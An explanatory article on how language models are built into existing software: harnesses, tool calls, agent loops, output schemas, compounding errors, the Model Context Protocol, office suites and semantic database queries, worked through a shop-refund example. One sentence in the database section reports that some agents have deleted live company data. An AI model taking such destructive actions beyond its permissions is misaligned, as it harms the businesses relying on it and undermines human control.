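# AI as a general-purpose technology built into existing software

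## How does software with AI added differ from a stand-alone AI system?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) either as a stand-alone program or as a part that developers have added to another program. A chess engine is a stand-alone program whose only job is to take a position on the board and return a move. A shop's customer support program, by contrast, stores orders, shows complaints to staff and issues refunds, and did so for years without AI. The shop's developers then added code that sends each complaint to a language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text, and uses the reply to decide who on the staff should see the complaint first. The program still handles customer support, but the model now does part of that work.

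The chess engine is a *stand-alone AI system* because its whole purpose is to play chess, and its inputs, outputs and users all belong to that task. The support program is *augmented software*, and the program to which the developers added the AI is the *host software*. The word *model* covers only the trained network, which takes an input and returns an output, though people often use the term more loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found almost twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model. It proposes that a model consists of an architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main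 law on AI, makes a similar distinction, under which a model becomes an AI system only when something more is added, such as a user interface. The distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chat application whose developers were on trial for producing obscene material, in which the court put the fault on the application and not on the underlying model.

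The *harness* is the code between the model and the rest of the support program. It controls what the model sees, which tools it may use and what happens to its output. Some papers call it a scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists its usual tasks as assembling the prompt, processing the answer, calling outside tools and tracking a task's progress. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it, a description that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes from the product's own documentation.

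Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. If the harness allows it, the model can return a *tool call*, a structured request to look up the order, instead of a sentence for someone to read. The harness, not the model, then runs the function or rejects the request. If the harness passes the result back, the model might request a refund, see that it went through, and then request an email to the customer. A model that chooses a series of tool calls in a loop, seeing each result before it chooses the next, is an *agent*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts even a single call to a model as a limiting case of an agent, but that seems too broad for the shop, where sorting a complaint is very different in practice from refunding a customer. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, and treats agents under the existing rules for models and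 systems.

The last term is *configuration*, which means one model in one harness with a given set of tools, data and permissions. If the shop raises the harness's maximum refund from £20 to £200, it creates a new configuration even though the model is unchanged.

### What the added part does

Engineers often say that a model adds reasoning to software, meaning in practice that the program can now judge, classify, plan and draft from loosely worded input. Ordinary code can easily apply a rule such as "refund if the customer bought the item less than 30 days ago", because the date is stored in a field, but it handles a complaint such as "there's a hairline crack, and I only noticed when my mother filled it" very poorly. Complaints forms have drop-down menus largely because the program could not classify complaints, so customers had to select a category themselves.

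The AI added to existing software can be a small component, as in the Decisions API, which OpenAI opened to all developers in October 2026. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. This one takes text, images or structured data, together with questions that the developer has written in advance. The Japanese news site Mynavi News, in *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供* (2026), illustrated its three forms of answer with damaged goods. The program can get back a probability that the product has visible damage, such as 0.9; a choice from a fixed list, such as return, exchange or repair; or a score for how bad the damage is. One request can carry up to 400 questions. OpenAI charges ten cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and nothing for output, so ten cents should cover a couple of thousand short complaints. The host program doesn't hold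 a conversation with the AI, but uses the number or label much as it would the result of any other function. Planning and drafting need a less restricted interface, since a shop can't list every sensible reply to a customer beforehand.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an architecture in which the language model does all the "reasoning", while the harness handles execution, memory, message routing and logging. Used this way, the word identifies which component does the work but doesn't explain how the network produces its answer. The preamble to the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, also uses the word broadly. It describes AI systems as "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling" and includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people encoded by hand. An engineer can print out the rules of such a system and follow the inference line by line,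 but the network's 0.9 for the cracked kettle comes with no such list. Both programs "reason" in the sense that they get from a description to a verdict, but this doesn't establish whether either process resembles what a shop assistant does.

### From expert systems to language models

The idea of building AI into other programs is older than language models, and it grew partly out of disappointment with expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s. These programs applied if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed. Expert systems were sold as replacements for human experts. Patrick Winston, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled that the boom rested on the idea that computers could do what experts did for less money.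 A rule of thumb for newcomers was to pick a first problem that takes a person more than an hour and less than a week.

Many of these systems also ran on special machines, separate from a company's other computers. Fritz Kunze, who had founded a company to sell the programming language Lisp, recalled at the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018) that Lisp workstations cost $100,000 each and that a crowd of firms were trying to sell software to run on them. He said the price was too high. Corporate computing departments were sceptical, and according to the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, most stayed sceptical even as products for ordinary mainframes came out and other users gained confidence.

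Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on an important subset of the first wave of commercial expert systems, using a catalogue compiled in 1987. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, and about a third were thriving. Systems were abandoned because users had not accepted them, developers had left, the move from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the organisation's priorities had shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain their short lives.

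Esther Dyson published *Release 1.0*, a newsletter with a small readership that the Computer History Museum describes as highly influential in the industry. She predicted that AI would not matter much commercially until it was built into mainstream, strategically important systems "like raisins in a loaf of raisin bread". According to TechRadar's *The next big lemming-like rush will be to artificial intelligence* (2026), Bill Gates was thinking along roughly similar lines in 1985, which the press was calling the year of AI, and wanted "softer software" that adapted to its users.

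In September 1997 Winston chaired a briefing for corporate managers at MIT and concluded that Dyson had been right. His *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* described a shift away from stand-alone systems that replaced costly experts. The newer systems drew on large databases, handled old and messy data, ran on standard operating systems, and usually left an important share of the work to a person. One speaker, Philip Brou of Ascent Technology, called AI "often a small part, but certainly an essential part" of what a customer paid for.

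The 1997 verdict is best read as an informed practitioner's opinion about a particular kind of AI component. Winston knew the field as well as anyone, but the summary gives examples and no count of embedded versus separate systems. He was also listed under Ascent Technology, which sold built-in AI, and the audience consisted of possible investors and customers. Gill's findings fit Dyson's view but don't quite confirm it. A system that staff never accepted and nobody maintained may well have failed because it was separate from their daily work, but it could equally have failed as part of that work.

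Each of those parts did one job. A bank that built a fraud detector could not also use it to sort its post. Sun and colleagues trace the change from single-task to general-purpose models through definitions. Those from 2016 to 2020 mostly tie a model to a specific task. The term "foundation model" appeared in 2021 for a model that developers could adapt to many tasks, and by 2023 European lawmakers were writing about general-purpose models. The definition they settled on, which the EU AI Act's *Recital 100* relies on, covers a model that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems.

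One language model now serves thousands of programs from unrelated makers. For example, early testers of the Decisions API included Box, which stores companies' documents; Datadog, which monitors their servers; Ramp, which handles their spending; and Speak, which teaches languages, according to *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report. Software makers used to build a different AI component for each program, and now they mostly buy from the same few suppliers. It is a separate question whether this makes AI a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense, which is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it.

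Some developers have moved back towards specialised parts. The engineers at those four companies were replacing full language models with the Decisions API because it was faster, and Speak cut the delay between actions from 1.4 seconds to 0.13. A start-up called TypeSafe already had a decision model named Jev. But these models are specialised only in the form of their answers. Unlike a fraud detector, they can still handle questions about kettles, server alarms or Spanish verbs.

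### Inputs, purpose and authority

A chess engine accepts only positions on a chessboard. There are a great many of these, but each is an arrangement of known pieces on 64 squares, and the program can reject anything else. A customer support program with AI added has to accept whatever customers send, such as a photograph, two complaints in one message, a joke, or a paragraph in Portuguese. Its developers can't restrict this input much without making customers use a drop-down menu again. They can restrict the output to a fixed list of choices, so augmented software commonly accepts nearly any input but produces only a few possible outputs.

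The two also differ in who decides what the AI is for. The makers of the chess engine decided this once, and their decision shaped everything they built. The company that trained the language model never had the shop in mind. Someone else later gave the model that purpose by writing instructions into the harness and choosing what to connect. The EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which places an AI system on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. *Article 3*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that part of the Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

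Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. For example, training may have pushed the shop's model towards replies that please people, while the shop wants complaints settled within its returns policy. Usually the same reply does both, but the two aims conflict when the reply that would please the customer is a promise of money that the policy doesn't allow.

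The chess engine has no authority to act. It returns a move, and a person or a game server plays it. The support program can pay refunds, but it gets that power from the host, which holds the password to the payment system, and the harness, which passes some requests along and blocks others, rather than from the model. Without the refund tool, the same model can only write about refunds. *150 毫秒极速响应* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a cautious arrangement for businesses that already have a rules engine (a program that applies their written policies). The model suggests a decision for the unclear cases, and the rules engine makes the final ruling.

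Engineers disagree on how far a harness should check the model's work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the harness "does not second-guess model outputs" and only runs and contains the actions. *What makes a harness a harness* treats polite instructions to the model as the weakest form of control, and says the harness should compare the agent's claims with the real state of things and leave sensitive steps to ordinary code. The two positions may be closer than they look, since a harness can accept the model's opinion that a crack is serious and still check in the database that the order exists. For a program that moves money, the stricter design seems clearly better because that sort of check adds almost no overhead.

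### Testing before release and change afterwards

Before releasing a new chess engine, developers can have it play the old one for tens of thousands of games and count the wins. They know what the inputs will look like, and nobody disputes what counts as a win. The support program is harder to test because no list of future complaints exists, and two managers may disagree about whether a given reply was good. The model's generality adds to the difficulty. Sun and colleagues observe that later definitions of AI systems allow for abilities that nobody specifically trained, and they conclude that approaches built on full specification and validation become vulnerable. Even if testers check every item in a specification, a general model will do things that the specification doesn't cover.

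The shop, however, has years of old complaints with known outcomes, knows its own returns policy, and can test the model with the exact tools and limits it means to use. The model's maker has none of these advantages, and even after testing the model on thousands of general tasks, it has no way to find out that one shop has set its refund limit carelessly.

After release, the chess engine on someone's laptop stays the same until the owner installs a new version. The support program can change in several ways, though usually not because its model keeps learning. According to the definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2024, which Sun and colleagues quote, a model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. But the model's maker may retire one version and offer another, and the shop may rewrite its policy, which the harness copies into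 every request. The harness itself also changes often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that harnesses change much faster than models are retrained, and that an update can alter which tools are available, how the program manages the model's context or when the loop stops, all without changing the model. Either the model or the harness can change without the other, although some makers reportedly tune their models for a particular harness.

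Some harnesses now serve several products. In *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's developer conference, 赛博禅心 (2026) writes that OpenAI announced it was open-sourcing the harness behind its coding tool Codex, its office product ChatGPT Work and its personal agents, called Dots. A change to that shared code could alter all three, and other companies can now build on it too. The legal term "adaptiveness" fits such changes poorly, because in the European Commission's text of Recital 12 it refers to self-learning after deployment, whereas a developer can change a product's behaviour by editing the harness.

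### Narrow or general, stand-alone or embedded

The chess engine is narrow and stands alone, while the model in the support program is general and embedded. But many other systems have narrow AI built into them or use general AI that stands alone.

| | Stands alone | Built into host software |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Chess engine | Readmission predictor in a hospital's record system |
| **General** | Chatbot such as ChatGPT | Language model in a shop's support program |

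Hospitals have used predictive models for decades. A typical one estimates how likely a patient is to be readmitted within a month, and it often runs inside the electronic record system that doctors and nurses use all day. It resembles the chess engine in that its inputs are a fixed list of fields and the hospital can test it against past patients whose outcomes are known. It also resembles the support program, because the record system determines whether a high score triggers an alert or goes unread in a corner of the screen, and a change in how the ward fills in a form can make the predictions wrong.

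The same record system may also contain a general model. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 American hospitals surveyed already had generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, integrated into their records, and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. Someone who knows only that a hospital has "AI in the record system" therefore knows very little about what could go wrong with it.

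ChatGPT has the opposite mix of traits. It accepts almost any input, which makes it hard to test, but people use it for its own sake, and one company controls both the model and the harness, as the makers of a chess engine control their whole program. The harness provides what the model lacks on its own, such as a chat window, memory of past conversations and web search. ChatGPT began as a stand-alone system but is becoming a host for other people's software. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and announces that outside developers can launch their own applications inside ChatGPT.

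The range of inputs and how much a developer can test in advance depend mostly on whether the model is narrow or general. Where the authority to act comes from and who can change the product after release depend mostly on whether the model is embedded in other software. Purpose depends on both. A narrow model is built for a particular purpose, while a general model needs someone to supply one, such as a shop's developer or a person typing into a chat window.

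*Recital 52* of the EU AI Act uses "stand-alone" in a different sense, for high-risk AI systems that are neither products themselves nor safety components of products. A feature that ranks job applicants inside a company's personnel software can therefore be a "stand-alone AI system" in law, even though it is built into a larger program.

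## How does an ordinary application hand work to a language model?

A program calls a language model much as it calls a payment company or a courier's tracking service, by sending a request over a network and waiting for the reply. The developer of a shop's support program has a list of every reply the payment company can send but no such list for the model, so much of the harness exists to handle replies the developer couldn't list in advance. In the version described here, the complaint about the cracked kettle goes through nine steps, and the model decides only two of them.

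### One refund from start to finish

When the customer presses "send" on the complaint form, the support program saves the message and runs a routine that its developers wrote. The host software controls when this routine runs, and the model does nothing until a request reaches it.

The program then gathers the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive. Here it includes the shop's standing instructions, the complaint, the customer's record and the relevant part of the returns policy. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes this step as a function that assembles separate pieces into one input. The model has no record of earlier complaints unless the program includes them.

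The returns policy may run to forty pages, so the harness includes only the passages that seem relevant to the complaint. Finding them is called *retrieval*. In a common version, the shop's software cuts the policy into short passages beforehand and uses a small network to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each incoming complaint the same way and copies the closest three or four passages into the context. The search can therefore match a complaint about a "hairline crack" to a passage on "goods damaged in transit", although the two share no words. The developers decide which documents to search and how many passages to take. If the search returns last year's policy, the main model may give the wrong answer even if it applies that policy correctly.

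Next comes the call itself. The harness sends the context to a model that the developers chose, along with a description of the form the reply must take. The reply might look like this:

```
{
  "problem": "arrived_damaged",
  "item": "kettle",
  "order_id": "48213",
  "customer_wants": "refund"
}
```

The model's first decision is what values to put in this reply. The reply is in JSON, a common format for writing data as named fields. The developers had already written the *output schema*, which lists the fields and what each may contain.

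Ordinary code then checks the reply against the shop's records. It looks up whether order 48213 exists, belongs to this customer, included a kettle, and was placed less than 30 days ago. The model cannot change the result. If the order belongs to somebody else, the program can call the model again with the error attached, or pass the complaint to staff.

If the reply passes, the harness calls the model again, this time with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a schema for its inputs. Here the model requests a refund, which is its second decision. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, which uses refunds as one of its examples, advises against making the model fill in anything the program already has. If the code has the order number, the refund tool should take no inputs, and the code should add the number itself. The model then decides only whether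 to request a refund for this order, and can't refund the wrong one by miscopying a digit.

The host software checks whether a request is permitted. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a £34 kettle. If the shop's limit for automatic refunds is £20, the software holds the request until a member of staff approves it, but if the limit is £200, the request goes straight through. The code should take the price from the order database, because the model could write the wrong amount.

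The host software also carries out the refund, using its own password for the payment system. Its code has to allow for a dropped connection. If the payment system pays but its confirmation never arrives, a program that simply tries again will pay twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, so the payment system can detect a repeated request.

Last, the program writes a log entry, and its developers decide what goes in. A useful entry would contain the complaint, the retrieved passages, the model version, both replies, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Without these, the shop would struggle to explain a bad refund later, since the model may reply differently if it is sent the same complaint again.

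### What an output schema guarantees

Developers used to get consistent formats by putting strongly worded instructions in the prompt. A schema is more reliable because software can enforce it while the model is writing. The model writes its reply one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested two ways of turning a schema into limits on which token can come next. One converts the schema into a text pattern and then into a finite-state machine, which is a table of states and the moves allowed from each.

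tianpan.co's *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* (2026) explains that, at each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose the model has written "arrived_" and the schema allows only "arrived_damaged" and "arrived_late". If the model gave "damaged" a probability of 60%, "late" 20% and everything else 20%, the software removes everything else, which raises "damaged" to 75% and "late" to 25%.

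OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says replies will always match the schema unless the model refuses the request for safety reasons or the reply reaches its length limit and stops early. The shop's program needs code to handle both cases.

Matching the schema also doesn't guarantee that order 48213 is the right order. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a series of texts, each with a question and a schema, and checked every value in the answers. The answers nearly always matched the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. The best scores were 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The marking was harsh, giving zero for "United States" where the answer key had "American" and for correct items in the wrong order. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step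 reasoning where they could, and newer models have since come out. A shop would probably do better than 83% today, but its developers would still be wrong to assume that a reply is correct because it matches the schema.

Tool calls have the same weakness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured whether models called the right function with the right inputs, first without and then with an enforced schema. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. The models also differed widely in how often they made no call when none was appropriate, as when a customer only wants to know where the kettle was made.

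*PlanCompiler* (2026) concludes that automatic checks can rule out structural errors, while errors of meaning need human review, tests or a repair loop. But the shop can check some of the meaning against its database. It can confirm that the customer bought a kettle, for example, but must rely on the model or a person to decide whether a hairline crack counts as damage under the policy.

### Three designs

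Developers can give a model more or less freedom. In the most restricted design, the program calls the model once and puts its answer in a field. The shop's program might ask the model for the type of complaint and write "arrived damaged" in the record. The model can choose the wrong category, but the rest of the program works as it did when customers used a drop-down menu.

A fixed pipeline makes several calls in an order that the developers chose. A fuller version of the shop's program might make five, in which the model classifies the complaint, identifies the order and item, picks the policy passage that applies, judges whether it covers the case, and drafts a reply. Ordinary code runs between the calls and selects the next one. The model's output affects that selection only where the developers built separate branches, such as one for damage and one for late delivery.

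An agent loop lets the model choose the route. The developers supply the tools and the goal, and the harness runs something like this:

```
context = instructions + complaint + customer_record + policy

repeat at most 8 times:
    reply = model(context, tools)        # the model decides here
    if reply has no tool calls:
        check reply, send it, and stop
    for each call in reply:
        if call is not valid:
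            result = "error: bad input"
        else if call is not permitted:
            result = "refused"
        else:
            result = run(call)
        write call and result to the log
        context = context + call + result

pass complaint to staff
```

The model makes all of its decisions in the marked line, and ordinary code does everything else. The inner loop handles replies that contain several tool calls. The limit of eight rounds caps the bill if the agent gets stuck. OpenAI's guide suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, since a short list improves accuracy. A short list also costs less, because the shop pays for the tool descriptions as input.

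The loop is most useful for complaints that the developers didn't foresee. Suppose a customer writes that their kettle arrived cracked, that the replacement went to an old address, and that the courier has already promised compensation. A fixed pipeline is unlikely to have a branch for this. An agent can look up both orders, read the courier's notes and work out what the shop still owes.

That freedom can also lower accuracy. *Less Is More* (2026) compared several designs for a chatbot that answers questions about program code. With the open model Qwen 72B, an agent loop got 25.0% of the results right and a more constrained design got 58.3%. The agent solved no task that the constrained design missed. Sometimes it kept calling tools to collect background information without reaching an answer, and sometimes it found the right answer but garbled it in the final reply. The models tested are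 weak by the standards of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller or absent with a current one. For routine complaints, a shop still has little reason to start with an agent, because its developers already know the steps.

### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the five calls in the shop's pipeline is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. All five are right in 0.98<sup>5</sup> of cases, or about 90%, so around 96 out of 1,000 complaints involve at least one error. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives figures for steps that are each right 99% of the time. Ten such steps all succeed 90.4% of the time, and a hundred all succeed only 36.6% of the time.

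If ordinary code catches four in five of the errors, and the program repairs them or sends them to a person who gets them right, the uncaught error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% a step. All five steps then go right for about 98% of complaints (0.996<sup>5</sup>), and the number of bad outcomes per 1,000 complaints drops from 96 to about 20. The checks flag roughly 80 errors per 1,000 complaints, and somebody has to deal with any that the program can't repair.

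Both figures depend on errors being independent, and often they aren't. One reason is that some complaints are hard at every step. Suppose nine complaints in ten are clearly written and each call gets them right 99% of the time, while the tenth is a rambling message about three orders and each call gets it right 89% of the time. The average is still 98% a step. All five calls now succeed in about 91% of cases, slightly more than before, because the errors fall on the same complaints. But customers with hard complaints get a fully correct result only 56% of the time.

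Errors also pass from one step to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of sales tax decisions, points out that a wrong classification at the start can distort later reasoning about the country, the rate and any exemptions. It adds that overall accuracy can be higher or lower than the product of the separate steps' accuracies, and that it can be lower when the handover between steps introduces new errors. A shop may see this lower accuracy if it tests each call on tidy examples and then feeds it the previous call's untidy output.

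If the later steps are right 98% of the time when given correct input, passing an error on to them doesn't reduce the 90% any further, because that complaint has already gone wrong. It does make the error harder to catch. If the first call picks the customer's toaster instead of the kettle, retrieval finds the toaster policy, the price matches the database, and the customer gets a polite, consistent reply about the wrong appliance. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this effect in a pipeline for financial figures, where each stage saw only the text from the stage before. The chance that a false figure escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. If the shop's checks caught only one error in ten, its overall success rate with checks would fall from 98% to about 91%.

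This makes early checks more valuable than late ones. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most failures that later stages couldn't repair began with a bad plan in the first stage. In the shop, confirming the order number right after the first call would catch the toaster error before any later step relied on it.

A model can complete a long chain of steps if each step is simple enough. With 99.99% accuracy at each step, it would have almost no chance of finishing a million independent steps without an error, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did so. The researchers broke the task into tiny steps and corrected errors along the way. Their method needs the right answer to be likely at each step and no wrong answer to be more likely. Because errors tend to occur together, they also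 treated a badly formatted reply as a sign that its reasoning might be wrong. The method would help less with returning a kettle, because a model that misreads the returns policy the same way every time will give the same wrong answer when asked again.

### A common way to connect tools

The shop's developers wrote the refund tool themselves, for one program. Someone who wants a general assistant to use a calendar, a document store and a sales database needs a connection to each, and every other assistant needs its own set. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade press, explains that *n* models and *m* tools need *n* × *m* connectors, but only about *n* + *m* if they all follow one standard. Five models and twenty tools would then need about 25 connectors instead of 100.

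The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner of a tool writes an MCP *server*, a program that puts the tool into a standard form. The AI application contains an MCP *client*, which connects to the server. MCP's documentation calls the AI application the "host", which is confusing here because the existing business software is often behind the server. A server can offer tools to run, data to read and ready-made prompts, according to an introduction from the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol.

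The client first requests a list of its tools from the server. The harness puts their names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, and the model outputs a request to use one. The client passes that request to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. MCP standardises these messages, but the sequence is the same as in the shop.

MCP is largely a way to let models use software that companies already had. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official servers, 89% of which relied wholly or partly on an existing web interface. These servers typically exposed only about a fifth of the interface's operations, and 92% of their tools simply passed requests through to it.

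The protocol doesn't specify when a person must approve a tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of these, 90.8% logged at least part of what happened and 77.2% let someone switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% could hold a tool call until a person approved it. One chat program, NextChat, recorded each request and ran it immediately. Another, ChatMCP, showed a box that stayed open until the user allowed or cancelled the call. A language model did most of the classifying, and the figures may not hold for commercial products because the applications were all open source. An application that only reads weather forecasts also has little need for approvals. Majeed and colleagues note, however, that with MCP the model decides by default which function runs and when, whereas developers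 who use an ordinary software library decide this in their code.

David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and the company released it as open source that November, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The project adopted formal rules for proposing changes in July 2025 and moved that December to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. By February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and its board chair comes from Amazon's cloud business (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a rule that gives companies building on MCP at least twelve months between a feature being marked as outdated and its removal.

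The July 2026 version made the protocol *stateless*, meaning each request contains everything a server needs to handle it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project also described a way to trace a tool call from the application through the server to whatever the server calls next, which would let the shop log a refund as one connected record.

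The new version of MCP lets a tool call pause for a confirmation or a missing detail. The application then sends the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that resuming a call is therefore a kind of retry, and cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP itself doesn't ensure a repeated request takes effect only once. A shop that offers refunds through MCP still needs to give each refund a unique reference to avoid issuing it twice.

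MCP is growing quickly by every available measure, though none of them counts useful work. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against more than 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated systems often download the same kit every time they build a program, so there are far fewer developers than downloads. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 servers in the official directory in mid-July and 24,135 in late August, but a listed server may have no users. Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. The foundation gives no totals, and a single request to prepare for a meeting can produce calls to a calendar,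 a chat service, an email account and a document store. According to @IT, Pinterest makes about 66,000 tool calls a month and estimates that they save 7,000 hours of work, or a little over six minutes a call.

A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* gives an example similar to the shop's. A support agent uses MCP to fetch a customer's history, then uses A2A to hand the case to a billing agent authorized to pay refunds.

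### Office and business suites

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI feature in Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs, a person starts the process by typing a request. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, Copilot first searches the person's emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to that data, and adds what it finds to the request. Microsoft calls this retrieval step *grounding*. Copilot then sends the expanded request to a language model and returns the answer to the application. *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, a Microsoft help page for ordinary users, describes a button that controls whether Copilot can draw on work data.

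The shop's program pays refunds with its own password, but Copilot can read only what the signed-in user has permission to read. Two colleagues who ask the same model for a summary of next year's budget in the same words may get different answers if only one of them can open the finance team's spreadsheet. If the company has mistakenly given all its staff access to that spreadsheet, Copilot can use it to answer any of them. Microsoft stores each exchange in the user's chat history, which differs from a log controlled by the employer because the user can delete it.

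Makers of business software have gone further towards agents. TechTarget's *Inside the push to turn AI agents into suite functionality* compares four of them. Salesforce includes ready-made agents for routine tasks in its standard subscriptions for smaller companies. Oracle has introduced 22 agent applications tied to business objectives and plans for people to hand over control in stages. Workday's agents use the personnel and finance records in its system and the permissions and approval rules that customers have already set up there. Zoom wants to turn what people agree on in meetings into finished work. TechTarget doubts that agents from different makers will work together smoothly, and notes that the companies talk about openness but compete mainly on how well agents work inside their own products.

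Some makers have instead opened their software to outside agents. Blender, a free program for 3D graphics, has an official MCP server, and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the animation program Cinema 4D both added one in September 2026. A film editor can now ask another company's assistant to sort the day's footage in DaVinci Resolve.

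## How is a language model put inside a database?

The shop's support program calls a model a few times for each new complaint. Its database may hold a million old complaints, and one question about them can take a million calls. At that scale, the price of each call and an error rate of 2% matter much more.

A database keeps data in *tables*. In the shop's complaints table, each row is one complaint and each column is a field, such as the date, the product or the customer's message. People and programs get data out with *queries*, usually written in a language called SQL. A query describes the result, such as the number of kettle complaints since 1 October, and a part of the database called the *query optimizer* chooses how to get it. If the optimizer estimates from its statistics that few rows are recent, it might choose to check the date first and then check the product only in those rows.

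### Three ways to connect a model

In *text-to-SQL*, a user types a question in English, a model translates it into SQL, and the database runs the result like any other query. The model uses the names of the tables and columns, perhaps with a few sample values, and finishes before the query runs. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), most early systems relied on fixed templates and hand-written grammars. Many current ones either prompt a general model or train one further on pairs of questions and queries.

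A *semantic operator* puts the model inside the query. No column in the shop's table records whether a product was cracked, and ordinary SQL can't reliably work it out from the message. An analyst can write that condition in English instead:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM complaints
WHERE received >= '2026-10-01'
  AND AI_FILTER(PROMPT(
    'Does this customer report a cracked product? {0}', message));
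```

The database sends each recent message to a model along with the question and counts the rows that get a yes. A person writes the SQL and the model reads the data, the reverse of text-to-SQL.

An agent can also use the database as a tool by sending it SQL queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes an agent built to look for mistakes in published test questions. It has one tool that runs a query and another that files a report and stops, and it can take up to 30 rounds. A semantic filter can only return yes or no for a row, whereas an agent can do whatever its database account allows, and some agents have deleted live company data.

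Some systems combine these approaches. *SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns an English question into a query containing semantic operators. In one example, a sports journalist wants to compare the year each basketball player entered the league with the year of his first major award, but the table has no entry year. The model can supply it from what it learned in training. An ordinary query uses only data that somebody put in the database, so the journalist would need to know which column came from the model.

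### What the operators return

*SEMA* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compactly defines the semantic filter, join and aggregate, and *SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025) defines classification in much the same way. Below, *T* and *U* are tables with *n* and *m* rows, *t* and *u* are single rows, *e* is an instruction in ordinary language, and *M* is the model.

| Operator | Definition | In words | Model calls |
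|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | { t ∈ T : M(t, e) = true } | Keep the rows that get a yes | n |
| Join | { (t, u) ∈ T × U : M(t, u, e) = true } | Keep the pairs of rows that get a yes | n × m |
| Classification | { (t, M(t, e)) : t ∈ T }, where M(t, e) is one of c₁, …, cₖ | Give each row a label from a fixed list | n |
| Aggregate | M({t₁, …, tₙ}, e) | Turn many rows into one text | 1, or more if the rows don't fit in one call |

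A semantic aggregate might list the three most common complaints about a kettle. It differs from COUNT, which the database computes exactly using ordinary arithmetic.

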